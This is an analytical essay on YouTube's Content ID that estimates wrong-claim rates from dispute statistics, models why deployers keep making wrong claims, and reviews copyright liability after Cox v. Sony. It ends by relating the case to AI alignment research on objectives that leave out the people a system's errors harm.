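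In 2025, uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9 percent of removals requested through the public webform, a little over 267,000 in all. That rate is 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice requires a name, an address and a willingness to be sued. A removal takes the whole video down and brings a strike, while most Content ID claims leave the video up. Impersonators and spiteful competitors can also use the webform.

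YouTube's other removal tools help separate these two explanations, because a removal has the same consequences for the uploader whichever tool the claimant used. According to YouTube, uploaders countered 7.5 percent of webform removals in the second half of 2023, compared with 1.8 percent of Copyright Match Tool removals and 1.5 percent of enterprise webform removals. Webform removals therefore probably drew more challenges because the requests were worse. But even the lowest of these rates was more than three times Content ID's 0.42 percent, which suggests that uploaders are also more likely to challenge a claim when they stand to lose more.

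### The figures since 2021

YouTube first published these numbers for the first half of 2021, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Dismissed 60% Of Copyright Claims Disputed In The First Half* (2021) reported them in full. The table gives the numbers for selected periods since then.

| Period | Content ID claims | Share disputed | Disputes won by uploaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 722,649,569 | 0.51% | 60% |
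| First half of 2022 | 757,993,607 | 0.49% | over 55% |
| Second half of 2022 | 826,242,639 | about 0.5% or less | over 60% |
| Second half of 2023 | 1,016,137,305 | 0.41% | 66.39% |
| 2024 | over 2.2 billion | about 0.54% | about 70% |
| 2025 | 2,502,941,368 | 0.51% | 67.42% |

TorrentFreak first reported the 2024 success rate as "over 65%", and Van der Sar later gave it as 70 percent. Both can be right, because YouTube tends to round down in its text. For the second half of 2023, YouTube wrote "over 65%" beside a chart that showed 66.39 percent. If the true rate for 2024 were 69.7 percent, for example, it would be "over 65%" and would also round to 70.

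Two other figures in circulation are less reliable. TorrentFreak's figure of 22 million disputes for 2024 is 1 percent of all claims, so it is an upper limit. The published dispute rates imply about 12 million. The EFF's figure of 772 million claims for the first half of 2021 is probably a typo for 722 million.

The average number of claims per half-year was about 70 percent higher in 2025 than in the first half of 2021, but the share that people dispute barely changed. Uploaders win disputes more often than they used to. They may have become better at choosing which claims to dispute, or claimants with more claims to manage may leave more disputes unanswered. YouTube's published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

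### What counts as winning

YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or does not respond within 30 days, but no one rules on whether the claim was right. The public figures combine claimants who looked at the video and released the claim with claimants who never read the dispute.

Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* took the 60 percent success rate for disputes in 2021 as a sign that claimants don't simply reject everything, though it doubted that a dispute should count as resolved in the uploader's favour when the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. That doubt is well founded, and it also weakens the first point, because the figures would not distinguish a claimant who ignores every dispute from one who always concedes.

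Berkowitz (2023), in *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, offers limited evidence of how uploaders win disputes. He used Beethoven's music to test how often Content ID and Rights Manager, Facebook's equivalent, make false claims. Arnórsson and colleagues report what happened to 29 claims in the study. Claimants explicitly released eight after a dispute, and the other 21 (72 percent) expired because the claimants did not respond within 30 days. All 29 would count as wins for the uploader.

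Berkowitz's sample is too small and too focused on Beethoven to estimate what share of YouTube's 8.66 million successful disputes in 2025 succeeded because the claimant didn't respond. His disputes were also unusually strong. About a third of disputes on YouTube fail, but none of his did, as one might expect given that Beethoven's compositions are out of copyright. His experiment does show that disputes can succeed at a high rate mostly because claimants don't respond.

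An uploader who was in the wrong can also win a dispute because the claimant didn't respond. Muzzey (2019), a composer with access to Content ID, complained that people file false counter-notices to get their videos back. He said the system had found between 100,000 and 120,000 videos with his music. If uploaders disputed his claims at the usual rate of about half a percent, he would have had more than 500 disputes to answer, each within 30 days. A record company can employ people to do this, but if a composer working alone missed a deadline, YouTube would record a win for the uploader even if the video had used his music without permission. A claimant who can't afford to sue may also lose a good case at the counter-notice stage.

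A lost dispute is no better as evidence that the claim was right, because the claimant made that decision too. YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 follow the claims through each later stage:

| Stage | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders left 99.58% unchallenged |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | Uploaders won 66.39% |
| Lost disputes | 1,405,147 | Uploaders did not appeal 93.97% |
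| Appeals | 179,008 | Uploaders won 54.29% |
| Lost appeals | 81,833 | Uploaders cancelled the appeal or deleted the video in 83.52% |
| Videos removed after an appeal | 13,486 | Uploaders sent counter-notices for 22.22% |

Uploaders with blocked videos who had skipped the dispute stage filed 94,343 of the appeals, over half the total. In those cases, the appeal was the first time anyone had asked the claimant to review the claim. The figures therefore don't show that claimants who rejected a dispute changed their minds in more than half of all appeals.

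### From reversed claims to an error rate

In 2025 uploaders won 67.42 percent of 12,840,608 disputes, so claimants gave up about 8.66 million claims at that stage. Dividing by the total gives

8.66 million ÷ 2,503 million = 0.35 percent.

That is Content ID's error rate only if uploaders dispute every wrong claim, win every such dispute, and never win against a rightful claim. These conditions are unlikely to all hold. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* argues that the real number of wrong claims is probably higher than the disputes suggest, partly because filters can't properly account for copyright exceptions. How much higher depends mainly on how many wrong claims go undisputed.

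Suppose for now that uploaders win whenever they dispute a wrong claim. Then

share of claims that are wrong = 0.35% × q ÷ d,

where d is the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute, and q is the share of reversed claims that really were wrong. The table shows how far the answer moves with d, first if every reversal marks a wrong claim and then if only half do.

| Share of wrong claims disputed (d) | Error rate if every reversal marks a wrong claim | Error rate if half do |
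|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| One in two | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| One in fifty | 17% | 8.6% |

There are at most 8.66 million wrong claims a year in the first row, and there could be 433 million in the last. YouTube's dispute figures are the same in every row, and YouTube doesn't publish d or q.

The formula also shows that Keller's estimate is not strictly the minimum he treats it as. He counted every successful dispute in the first half of 2021 as an unjustified action, but some were presumably rightful claims that lapsed. But uploaders must also lose some disputes over wrong claims, because the claimant can refuse to back down, and those cases make the true rate higher. If uploaders won only 80 percent of disputes over wrong claims, every figure in the table would rise by a quarter.

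Of the error rates in the table, a few percent is easier to believe than 17 percent. In their upload tests, Bechtold and colleagues found that 45 percent of free recordings and about 55 percent of protected ones drew claims. At those rates, wrong claims on free recordings would make up 3.5 percent of all claims if about 4 percent of the music people uploaded was free. They would make up 17 percent only if about a fifth was free, which seems too high for a site where people mostly use current songs. The tests didn't cover quotation, parody or paid licences, and nobody knows how many wrong claims those would add, but it would take a great deal of lawful quotation to bring the rate to 17 percent.

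### Claims that are right, or too small to fight

The simplest explanation for the low dispute rate is that most claims are correct. Muzzey's count offers some support for this. He said that about 900 of the 100,000 or more videos Content ID had found with his music were licensed, or less than 1 percent. Unlike the software and outside researchers, he knew who had bought a licence. His count is rough and ignores fair use. Fair use probably matters less for him than for a record label, because the videographers he describes put his music behind their clients' videos, and such use is rarely commentary on the music.

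Rights holders sometimes cite surveys too. *Section 512* (2017), a survey of individual creators by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reports that almost none of them had received a takedown notice from another owner, and concludes that the notice system does not harm innovation. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because people who have never received a notice can't tell us how often notices are wrong, and creators who answer a copyright group's questions about monitoring their own work are probably not the ones who make remixes.

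Uploaders disputed 0.97 percent of manual claims and 0.42 percent of automated ones in the second half of 2023. The lower rate for automated claims, which YouTube credits to years of tuning, also fits the view that the software is mostly right. But part of the difference may arise because manual claims include very brief uses that the software missed, which are more likely to be lawful quotations.

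But a low dispute rate is what one would expect even from a much less accurate system, because the typical claim involves so little money. YouTube paid rights holders about $3 billion through Content ID in 2023 and 2024. In those two years it processed about 4.2 billion claims, counting the 980 million in the first half of 2023 that TorrentFreak's *YouTube Content ID Copyright Claims Increased 25% in a Year* reported. That works out at

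$3 billion ÷ 4.2 billion claims = about 70 cents a claim.

The average is crude because older claims keep earning and a few popular videos must account for much of the money, so the typical claim is probably worth even less. Someone with a two-thirds chance of winning back 70 cents has an expected gain of 47 cents from disputing, which is hardly worth the time it takes to fill in the form.

Most uploaders would not get the 70 cents anyway. Every channel in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme automatically has access to the Copyright Match Tool, and YouTube reported that a little over 2.5 million channels had that access in late 2022. Earlier that year it had put the total number of channels at more than 2 billion, so roughly one channel in 800, at most, could share in advertising revenue. The share of claimed videos that could have earned money is higher, because many of the other channels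 never post anything and professionals post more than most people. For a parent with a video of a school concert, though, a claim means that advertisements appear and someone else is paid for them. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* states that a claim brings no strike and usually doesn't affect the channel.

If this explains most of the silence, d could be very low and the harm to each person small. Wrong claims would then matter mainly in total, because a claimant who collects a few cents from each of a million videos makes tens of thousands of dollars. The dispute rate would also reflect the losses of people who live off their videos much better than it would reflect the errors that affect everyone else.

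### Fear of strikes

The EFF's explanation is that uploaders are afraid. YouTube's figures allow a partial test, because the danger differs sharply between the stages.

A first dispute very rarely ends in a strike. In the first half of 2022, uploaders filed 3,690,786 disputes, and 24,931 removals followed, or one for every 148 disputes. In the second half of 2023, there was about one removal for every 317 challenges. An uploader who loses the dispute can stop there, keep the video up and let the claimant have the money. An uploader who knew this would have little reason to fear filing a first dispute.

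The risk is much greater for someone who appeals. Claimants answered 46 percent of appeals in the second half of 2023 with a formal removal request, and five out of six uploaders who faced one cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. A year earlier the proportion was 70 percent. Most of these uploaders were evidently trying to avoid the strike. This is the best evidence in YouTube's own data that strikes change people's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about wrong claims, because an uploader who had been bluffing about a licence would cancel, and so would a film reviewer with a sound fair-use argument and two strikes already.

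The 1.32 million lost disputes that nobody appealed in those six months are similarly hard to interpret. Some uploaders probably accepted that they were wrong, some weren't eligible to appeal, and some probably decided that a few dollars weren't worth risking a strike. The number in each group is unknown.

Uploaders may still be afraid to dispute a claim when the risk at the first stage is low, because people respond to the risk they imagine. On its page about disputing claims, YouTube warns that "repeated or malicious abuse" of the process can bring penalties against the video or channel, and suggests that uploaders who are unsure may want legal advice. The warning is reasonable for someone disputing claims on pirated films, but a music teacher who has never disputed anything might read it as advice to leave the claim alone.

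Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, looked for this kind of deterrence among internet users generally. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 people and analyzed 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts targeted by takedown notices. He concluded that notices may discourage people from a range of online activities, and that women and poorer people are probably affected more. Telling people about their rights could reduce the effect.

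Penney told Lumen, the archive of takedown notices, that the survey explored hypothetical scenarios similar to receiving a notice. It did not ask what people had done after receiving one. Answers to hypothetical questions are an unreliable guide to behaviour, because people might feel braver or more frightened when imagining a legal threat than when they receive one. His study also concerned takedown notices, which carry more legal weight than a Content ID claim. The study makes the EFF's explanation more plausible but does not give a value for d.

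Research on YouTube creators is closer to the subject but less useful for estimating how common the problem is. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos in which creators discussed copyright enforcement. The creators complained of false claims that ignored fair use or served some ulterior motive, and blamed other creators and media companies as well as YouTube. The videos are good evidence of what angers creators, but they can't show how many people are affected and never complain, because they include only creators who spoke publicly.

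### Not knowing the rules

Many uploaders may not know that they have a case. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021) 2*, an entry in a catalogue of copyright research, summarises a large online survey of fan creators, who make new work out of existing films, songs and characters. About 75 percent were unfamiliar with the DMCA, and even those who had heard of it could not describe it properly. Most still saw either the law or Content ID as an obstacle to their creativity and legal rights. One suggested reason is that both Content ID and the takedown process are opaque.

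People who rework other people's material ought to know more about copyright than the average uploader, so ignorance of it is probably at least as common among other YouTube users. The survey's findings help explain why someone might misjudge a claim, but they are a weaker explanation for doing nothing about it, because a person can find the "Dispute" button without being able to describe a statute.

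Counter-notices show more directly how people cope with the formal rules. YouTube forwarded 21.4 percent of the counter-notices it received over removals in the second half of 2023 and refused 75.8 percent. In one refusal it gives as an example, the person wrote "I gave credit to the copyright owner", but giving credit is no substitute for permission. Some of the refused uploaders had no right to the material, but others may have had a good case and explained it badly.

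Uploaders challenged 9.9 percent of webform removals, but if YouTube forwarded the same share of counter-notices to claimants in 2025 as in 2023, claimants saw a counter-notice for only about 2 percent of webform removals.

Legal expertise doesn't always help in a dispute, as New York University's law school found with its video of a panel discussion about songs. After the video came back, Weinberg (2020) wrote that YouTube's system was probably the most expensive and sophisticated of its kind, and inferred that smaller sites' systems are likely to be worse.

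### Videos that change before anyone can dispute

Since March 2021 YouTube has warned uploaders about likely claims during upload, before a video is public. Uploaders can dispute at that point, or they can cut the flagged clip, which is quick and carries no risk. If the clip was a lawful quotation, the dispute figures don't count its loss. Harry Brewis's trimming of *RWBY* footage, for example, would hardly show up in YouTube's success rates.

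Some people censor themselves before any claim is made. In *Content Creators Between Platform Control and User Autonomy*, an interview study, an aspiring professional described getting "a bit paranoid" in copyright's grey areas and wondering whether to make a cut, because on YouTube "it can be over relatively quickly". Creators in the study also worried about losing advertising income from videos that had been up for months or years. These are a few people's accounts, and some of their worries concerned YouTube's rules for advertisers rather than copyright. They do show how deterrence could be widespread without lowering the number of claims that people dispute, because a creator who leaves a clip out doesn't receive a claim for it.

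### Auditing the claims that nobody disputes

YouTube could find out how many undisputed claims are wrong by drawing some at random and having people check them. In a sample of 2,000, the three main error rates in the inference would look very different:

- If 0.35 percent were wrong, reviewers would find about 7 wrong claims.
- If 3.5 percent were wrong, they would find about 70.
- If 17 percent were wrong, they would find about 340.

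Sampling error is unlikely to make one of these results look like another. Urban and colleagues reviewed a sample of nearly the same size, so the work is manageable. Reviewers would need the video, the reference file and the claimant's proof of ownership. They would also have to ask the uploader about any licence, which is one reason outsiders can't do the audit alone.

Reviewers' mistakes would be the main technical problem. If they wrongly faulted 2 percent of proper claims, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 false alarms, far more than the 7 real errors in the lowest case. A second team would have to recheck every claim the first team had marked as wrong, and some it had passed, without seeing the first team's verdicts. Reviewers would still disagree about fair use in some videos. The audit could report those cases separately from clear errors, such as a claim on a Beethoven sonata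 by someone who owns neither the sonata nor the recording.

A second sample, of disputes that uploaders won, would supply q. Reviewers would sort the disputed claims into released and lapsed ones and check how many of each had been wrong. With both samples, YouTube could divide the number of wrong claims that uploaders disputed by the total number of wrong claims to get d. It could also draw a sample in proportion to advertising revenue to measure how much money went to the wrong party. This could differ greatly from the share of claims that are wrong, since one popular video can earn more than thousands of others combined.

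The audit would not show why people had stayed silent. To find out, YouTube could ask the uploaders in the sample or run an experiment. It could tell a randomly chosen group of people with new claims that a first dispute very rarely leads to a strike, and leave the warning as it is for everyone else. If the first group disputed more, fear or ignorance had kept some of them from disputing. If reviewers found that most of the extra disputes were justified, many wrong claims had been going unchallenged. If most were hopeless, the present warning would be working roughly as YouTube intends.

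## Why the deployer's objective leaves out the people its errors harm

YouTube could have people check 2,000 random claims at very little cost, but it has published no such audit. One possible reason is that YouTube and its partners lose almost nothing when a claim is wrong, which could also explain why wrong claims keep coming. The main rival explanations for the persistent errors are the limits of the software and the incentives in copyright law. A simple model helps work out how much each factor contributes.

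### When it pays to claim

Suppose the software finds a possible match, and the deployer has to choose between claiming the video and leaving it alone. Call the chance that a claim would be wrong p. If the video infringes and the deployer leaves it alone, the deployer loses L. If it makes a wrong claim, it loses c. Claiming therefore costs it p × c on average, and leaving the video alone costs (1 − p) × L. Claiming is cheaper whenever

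p < L ÷ (L + c).

The uploader's loss from a wrong claim, h, appears nowhere in that formula. A deployer that counted it would claim only when

p < L ÷ (L + c + h).

In an invented example where L is $10, c is 50 cents and h is $20, including the uploader's loss lowers the threshold from 95 percent to 33 percent. If a match has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, claiming it costs the deployer 30 cents on average and leaving it alone costs $4, so the deployer claims it. Including the uploader's loss raises the average cost of claiming to $12.30.

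*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (2023), by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the economist Pengfei Zhang, starts with a similar problem. In their model, a platform must decide whether to remove a post when it can only estimate how likely the post is to be harmful.

The gap between the two thresholds depends heavily on who the uploader is:

| Invented case | L | c | h | Deployer claims below | Threshold if it counted the uploader |
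|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 | $0.50 | $20 | 95% | 33% |
| Home video, where a claim diverts 70 cents | $10 | $0.50 | $0.70 | 95% | 89% |
| Uploader who can make a mistake expensive | $10 | $20 | $20 | 33% | 20% |

The average claim paid roughly seventy cents in 2023 and 2024. Leaving out the uploader's loss barely changes the decision when a home video earns that much, but it matters far more when a critic could lose a sponsor.

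In practice c rises when disputes take up staff time, popular uploaders leave, newspapers report a mistake, or a court or regulator penalises wrongful claims. A rights holder that keeps making bad claims also risks losing access to Content ID.

The thresholds matter only for uncertain matches. If someone uploads a whole film that is still in cinemas, the chance of a wrong claim is tiny and both formulas give the same answer.

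### What better software could fix

If Content ID could reliably tell one pianist's recording of Bach from another's, p would be close to zero or one for most classical recordings. Many of the wrong claims in the upload tests would probably disappear, but claims on licensed music would remain.

YouTube could fix several known problems without better software. It could add a question about when a copyright expires to the form that rights holders fill in. Content ID already identifies where a match starts and ends, so if a fifteen-minute video uses one minute of music, YouTube could pay the music's owner for only that minute. It could also require rights holders to review a match before claiming it, as it already does for some uncertain matches and for everyone who uses the Copyright Match Tool.

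The same match can also have very different results. One studio blocks every video containing its footage, while another only tracks videos that contain its own. Both get the same information from the software, so the limits of matching technology can't explain the difference.

### Liability for leaving material up

US copyright law makes missing a copy much riskier for a platform than removing a lawful video. If a platform loses the safe harbour and a court holds it liable, it can owe up to $150,000 per work. If the platform removes a lawful video in good faith after a notice, and follows the counter-notice procedure, the law protects it from the uploader's claims. These rules make L large and c small in the model.

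YouTube's history fits this fairly well. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning*, its founders at first risked leaving up infringing videos that brought in traffic, and platforms later tended to remove too much to avoid lawsuits. Uploaders with lawful videos had little to do with either decision. Content ID helped YouTube in court. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) notes that Viacom limited its lawsuit to what had happened before YouTube introduced the system.

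If fear of liability is the main cause of wrong claims, *Cox v. Sony* should reduce them. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), reports that over two years Cox cut off only 32 customers under its thirteen-strike policy for repeat infringers, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Unpaid bills cost Cox money directly, whereas infringement mostly cost the record companies. Cox still won in the Supreme Court, and the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold online platforms liable for their users' infringement too.

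Like Perkins Coie, Ochoa nevertheless expects hosts to keep following notice and takedown. A host risks vicarious liability, and because it stores the copies on its own servers, a court might also treat it as a direct infringer. Neither theory requires intent, and the safe harbour protects a host against both.

Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Cox* goes. Six days after the decision, a federal judge in California let a photographer continue his lawsuit alleging that Twitter had ignored takedown notices for 111 photographs. The judge accepted, at that early stage, that ignoring the notices could make Twitter a direct infringer, and *Cox* does not cover direct infringement. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes that an appeals court could reverse every part of the ruling. He also notes that another California judge rejected a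 similar argument in June, in *Art Records v. YouTube*.

*How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a review of the early rulings by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the Twitter case more weight. It emphasises that Cox had at least discouraged infringement, while Twitter had allegedly done nothing. A platform that reads the case this way would be wise to keep answering notices.

Courts have also split over whether advertising income is enough for vicarious liability. In the Twitter case, the claim went forward on an allegation that the photographs brought in traffic and revenue. In *Barnes v. Sanchez*, decided in July, YouTube won because the plaintiff alleged only that it made money from hosting videos in general, not that anyone had come to the site for the infringing ones. Goldman notes in *YouTube Exits Copyright Lawsuit Over YouTubers' Videos* that YouTube won without using the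 safe harbour. The plaintiff had no lawyer, though, and a record company would presumably have written a better complaint.

*Cox* offers less protection to a platform that makes copies itself. The owners of 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, sued Meta over the music libraries it offers users. The court dismissed every claim that blamed Meta for its users' infringements but let the claim that Meta had reproduced and stored the songs without permission proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

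Some signs suggest that platforms now need the safe harbour less. Textbook publishers had sued Google over advertisements for counterfeit books, and Google gave up its safe-harbour defence after *Cox*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). The publishers had wanted to see takedown notices that others had sent to Google, but the judge said the publishers no longer needed those notices. If other platforms do the same as Google, outsiders may find it harder to learn how platforms handle notices.

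eBay also used *Cox* to end a lawsuit at an early stage. That case probably would have failed anyway, as Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, says, because eBay had honoured the owner's notices. One copyright lawyer, Suzanne Hengl, told Bloomberg Law that she did not expect "a material shift" in online enforcement, according to *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*.

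The model gives another reason to expect only a small change. Suppose *Cox* cuts a platform's loss from a missed copy from $10 to $2. With c still at 50 cents, the platform would claim whenever the chance of error was below 80 percent, down from 95 percent. To lower the threshold to 33 percent by reducing liability alone, L would have to fall to about 24 cents. The platform would then have little reason to look for infringing copies, which would hurt musicians. Making wrong claims more expensive would protect uploaders with much less harm to rights holders.

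YouTube also needs licences from the big record companies, which can bargain harder or withhold music if YouTube misses too many copies. This part of L doesn't depend on lawsuits, so *Cox* doesn't change it.

### Who earns from a wrong claim

So far the model has assumed that a wrong claim costs the deployer something. When a label monetises a video, a wrong claim can make money instead. Suppose a claim costs the label 50 cents to administer and brings in 70 cents of advertising revenue. Then c is minus 20 cents, and the threshold becomes

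10 ÷ (10 − 0.20) = 102 percent.

Since p can't exceed 100 percent, the label would profit even from a claim that was certain to be wrong. Most labels presumably don't make claims they know to be false. But a label that made false claims through carelessness would have no financial reason to look for them unless enough uploaders disputed them.

YouTube keeps its share of the advertising revenue whether the rest goes to the uploader or the claimant, so it has little direct stake in who is right. The companies that manage Content ID for smaller copyright owners have more at stake, because they earn a percentage of every monetised claim, including the wrong ones. Bechtold put their usual fee at 20 to 30 percent of revenue. At 25 percent, a million wrong claims worth 70 cents each would earn them $175,000.

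Firms that send takedown notices earn fees from rights holders, and the terms of those contracts are rarely public. The type of fee would affect how careful the firms are. A firm that charged per notice would gain by sending more of them. A flat monthly fee would remove that incentive but give the firm a reason to spend as little as possible on each notice. A firm that charged only for successful removals would want to avoid dead links, but it would still get paid when Google wrongly delisted a lawful page. The owner of that page is not the client under any of these arrangements.

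Checking a request also costs far more than sending one. MarkMonitor's 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had already closed make sense if nobody was paying it to check them. Human review would be hard even for Link-Busters, which has a good record. Spending one minute on each of its 3.2 billion requests in 2025 would have taken about 53 million hours, or nearly 27,000 full-time staff. It seems to avoid many errors more cheaply by concentrating on a few sites.

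The cost of checking rights data raises a similar problem. Suppose it takes an hour, at $40, to find out whether a rights holder really owns what is in a reference file. If 2 percent of files are wrong, and each wrong file produces 100 wrong claims, one check prevents two wrong claims on average. With the invented losses used earlier,

- the deployer saves 2 × $0.50 = $1;
- the deployer and the uploaders together save 2 × $20.50 = $41.

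The check is barely worth its cost if the harm to uploaders is counted, and otherwise wastes $39. Checking all 50 million files that Content ID held a decade ago would cost $2 billion, so a sensible deployer would start with the riskiest, such as classical recordings and files that attract unusually many disputes.

### Economic models of copyright filters

The threshold model treats the software as fixed. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) lets the platform choose how strict a filter to build. A stricter filter catches more infringing uploads but blocks more lawful ones. The platform earns advertising revenue from whatever stays up, and pays for the filter and for handling notices.

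With no liability at all, their platform wouldn't build a filter, because blocking anything reduces its advertising income. Under a safe harbour it builds one, mainly to save itself the cost of dealing with notices. It still ignores the enjoyment of viewers, the benefit to uploaders, and the harm to rights holders from copies that nobody detects. Ignoring viewers and uploaders makes the filter too strict, while ignoring undetected copies makes it too weak. From their equations, the filter is too weak overall when

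(1 − β)(1 − η)H > (V + B)[γβ + (1 − β)(1 − η)].

β is the share of uploads that are lawful, η is the chance that the rights holder detects an infringing upload that got past the filter, and H is the harm if nobody detects it. V is the benefit to viewers, and B is the benefit to the uploader. γ is how often the filter blocks lawful uploads compared with infringing ones.

Suppose η is one half and γ is one tenth. If 90 percent of uploads are lawful, the filter is too weak whenever H is more than 2.8 times V + B. If 99 percent are lawful, H has to be more than about 21 times V + B. The same platform could therefore be too lenient with full-length films, where piracy is common and costly, and too strict with film reviews, which is roughly what Hollywood studios and video essayists, respectively, complain about.

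De Chiara and colleagues worry more about weak filters. They would remove the safe harbour for platforms that only take material down when asked, and charge the platform for each infringement that a rights holder detects. The charge would be lower where viewers and uploaders benefited more from the material, and could in principle become a subsidy.

They also model a platform's decision to challenge a notice. It gains by doing so only if

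chance the upload is lawful × (advertising revenue + payment from the losing claimant) − chance it infringes × damages > legal costs.

A platform might earn $5 from a video, owe $750 in damages if the video infringes, and receive nothing from a claimant who loses. Even if it is 99 percent sure that the video is lawful, it expects to gain $4.95 and lose $7.50 by keeping it up, before legal fees, so it takes the video down. A rights holder who knows that platforms always do this has no reason to spend money making notices more accurate. Higher damages against platforms can therefore lead to more careless notices. Conversely, *Cox* could help uploaders a little, because a platform that expects to pay less in damages can better afford to reject a bad notice.

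They propose that claimants who lose in court pay an amount linked to the damages they could have won. In one of their numerical examples, an infringement does 1,000 units of harm. If the platform must pay the full 1,000 when it loses, the claimant should pay about 670 when it loses. If claimants never pay anything, damages against the platform should be only about 12.

The model leaves out things that matter on YouTube. Its uploaders can't dispute a removal, so none of them fears a strike, and its courts are right on average. The regulator also has to know a great deal, such as how much harm an undetected copy causes. *The Economics of Online Copyright* (2025), a short summary by the same researchers, mentions two extensions. Monetisation can benefit society when an infringement does little harm, which supports YouTube's case for it. And if a platform buys its filter from an outside company,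 the law also has to allow for that company's incentives.

In one of their simulations, the best policy raised total welfare by 38 percent compared with the current rules but left viewers and uploaders worse off, so counting uploaders' interests would not always help them. Rights holders gained, presumably because the filter blocked more infringing copies. The simulation assumed that rights holders never send mistaken notices, so it probably makes strict enforcement look better than it is. Still, an uploader of pirated films would lose under almost any rule that weighed everyone's interests fairly.

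De Chiara and colleagues point out that lawmakers could also overlook the people harmed by filtering errors. If they considered only the platform's profits and the rights holder's losses, they would set the charge too high for every platform, and platforms would build filters that were too strict.

### Rights holders who cannot get in

Restricted access to Content ID also leaves out independent musicians whose songs are not in the system. The model can account for this too, because L is the platform's loss from a missed copy, not the musician's. A major label can sue or withhold its catalogue, but YouTube would lose little if one jazz composer left. If missing a copy of one of her songs costs YouTube 10 cents, and a wrong claim still costs it 50 cents, it would claim only when the chance of error was below 17 percent. YouTube might not even consider it worth the cost to admit her to Content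 ID.

Maria Schneider sued YouTube to get all creators access to Content ID, according to TorrentFreak's *What Remains of Content ID Lawsuit Seems Unlikely to Change YouTube* (2023). She and two companies argued that YouTube broke copyright law by withholding access. They also alleged that YouTube stripped uploads of embedded information identifying a work's owner, which made copies harder to find. In *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners’ Demands for Content ID Access*, Goldman expresses surprise that the case survived YouTube's attempt to end it before trial.

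Schneider also asked to sue on behalf of four classes of other owners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts* denied this request "across the board". The main obstacle was commonality, the requirement that class members share important questions that a court can answer for all of them at once. Copyright cases often fail this test because ownership, licences and fair use differ from one work to the next. Content ID avoids this difficulty by accepting what the rights holder enters in a form.

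The trial was due to start on Monday, 12 June 2023. On the Friday before, an appeals court refused to hear Schneider's appeal over the classes. Two days later, she and the companies dropped the case permanently, each side paying its own costs, as Complete Music Update reported. No jury considered whether YouTube could lawfully keep small owners out. Without a class action, each owner would have to sue alone, probably at a cost far greater than the value of the missing claims.

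YouTube defends restricting access to Content ID by pointing to its open webform, where it judged more than 6 percent of removal requests abusive. In the threshold model, a 6 percent chance of error is a reason not to claim only if a wrong claim is about sixteen times as bad for the deployer as a missed copy. That ratio isn't absurd, since one bad reference file can affect many videos, and open access would attract more fraud because Content ID pays money. But YouTube can hardly be using the same ratio for its approved partners, whose matches usually take effect without human review. Vetting partners may justify some of that difference, but it did not prevent the many claims on free recordings in the upload tests.

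### Goals that leave something out

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on AI alignment by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants. Social alignment also covers its effects on everyone else, including harms that the operator doesn't bear. When Content ID gives a label all the advertising money from a video with one minute of its music, it is doing what the label and YouTube set it up to do. Making the system more reliable wouldn't help the uploader, because her conflict is with the people who chose the settings. Korinek and Balwit accordingly see a larger role for governance in social alignment than in direct alignment.

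*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned if it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of "relevant humans". Whether Content ID fits that definition depends on whether uploaders count as relevant humans, which is the point in dispute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about a system whose objective includes only some of the things its principal cares about. The principal always prefers more of each thing, but all of them draw on limited resources. Past a certain point, the system can therefore get more of one thing only by giving up some of another. If it keeps optimising, it takes resources away from whatever the objective omits until nothing more can be taken. The paper derives the conditions under which this makes the principal's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

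The advertising money from a claimed video is a limited resource of this kind. If the label's setting maximises only the label's income, the uploader's share goes to zero, and this is usually what happens. Other assumptions fit less well. An uploader can lose her income and her account, but her losses are limited. YouTube also can't keep taking more and more from uploaders, because it needs their videos.

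The theorem also concerns a principal who forgot to mention something she values. She will want to correct the objective once she notices, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting her update it over time can improve the results. A record label that collects money from someone else's lawful review has not forgotten anything it values, and correcting the mistake would reduce its income.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that poor information makes such problems worse in AI systems generally. When few people dispute copyright claims, YouTube gets poor information about which claims are wrong.

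### When deployers do count outsiders

Deployers do sometimes care about the people their errors harm. YouTube holds advertising money during a dispute and pays staff to look for bad reference files, although it could save money by doing neither. Google usually refuses requests to delist Wikipedia or *The New York Times*. De Chiara and colleagues find that if viewers value original videos, a platform already has a commercial reason to invest in its filter. German law requires platforms to respect protections for some lawful uploads, even when doing so is unprofitable.

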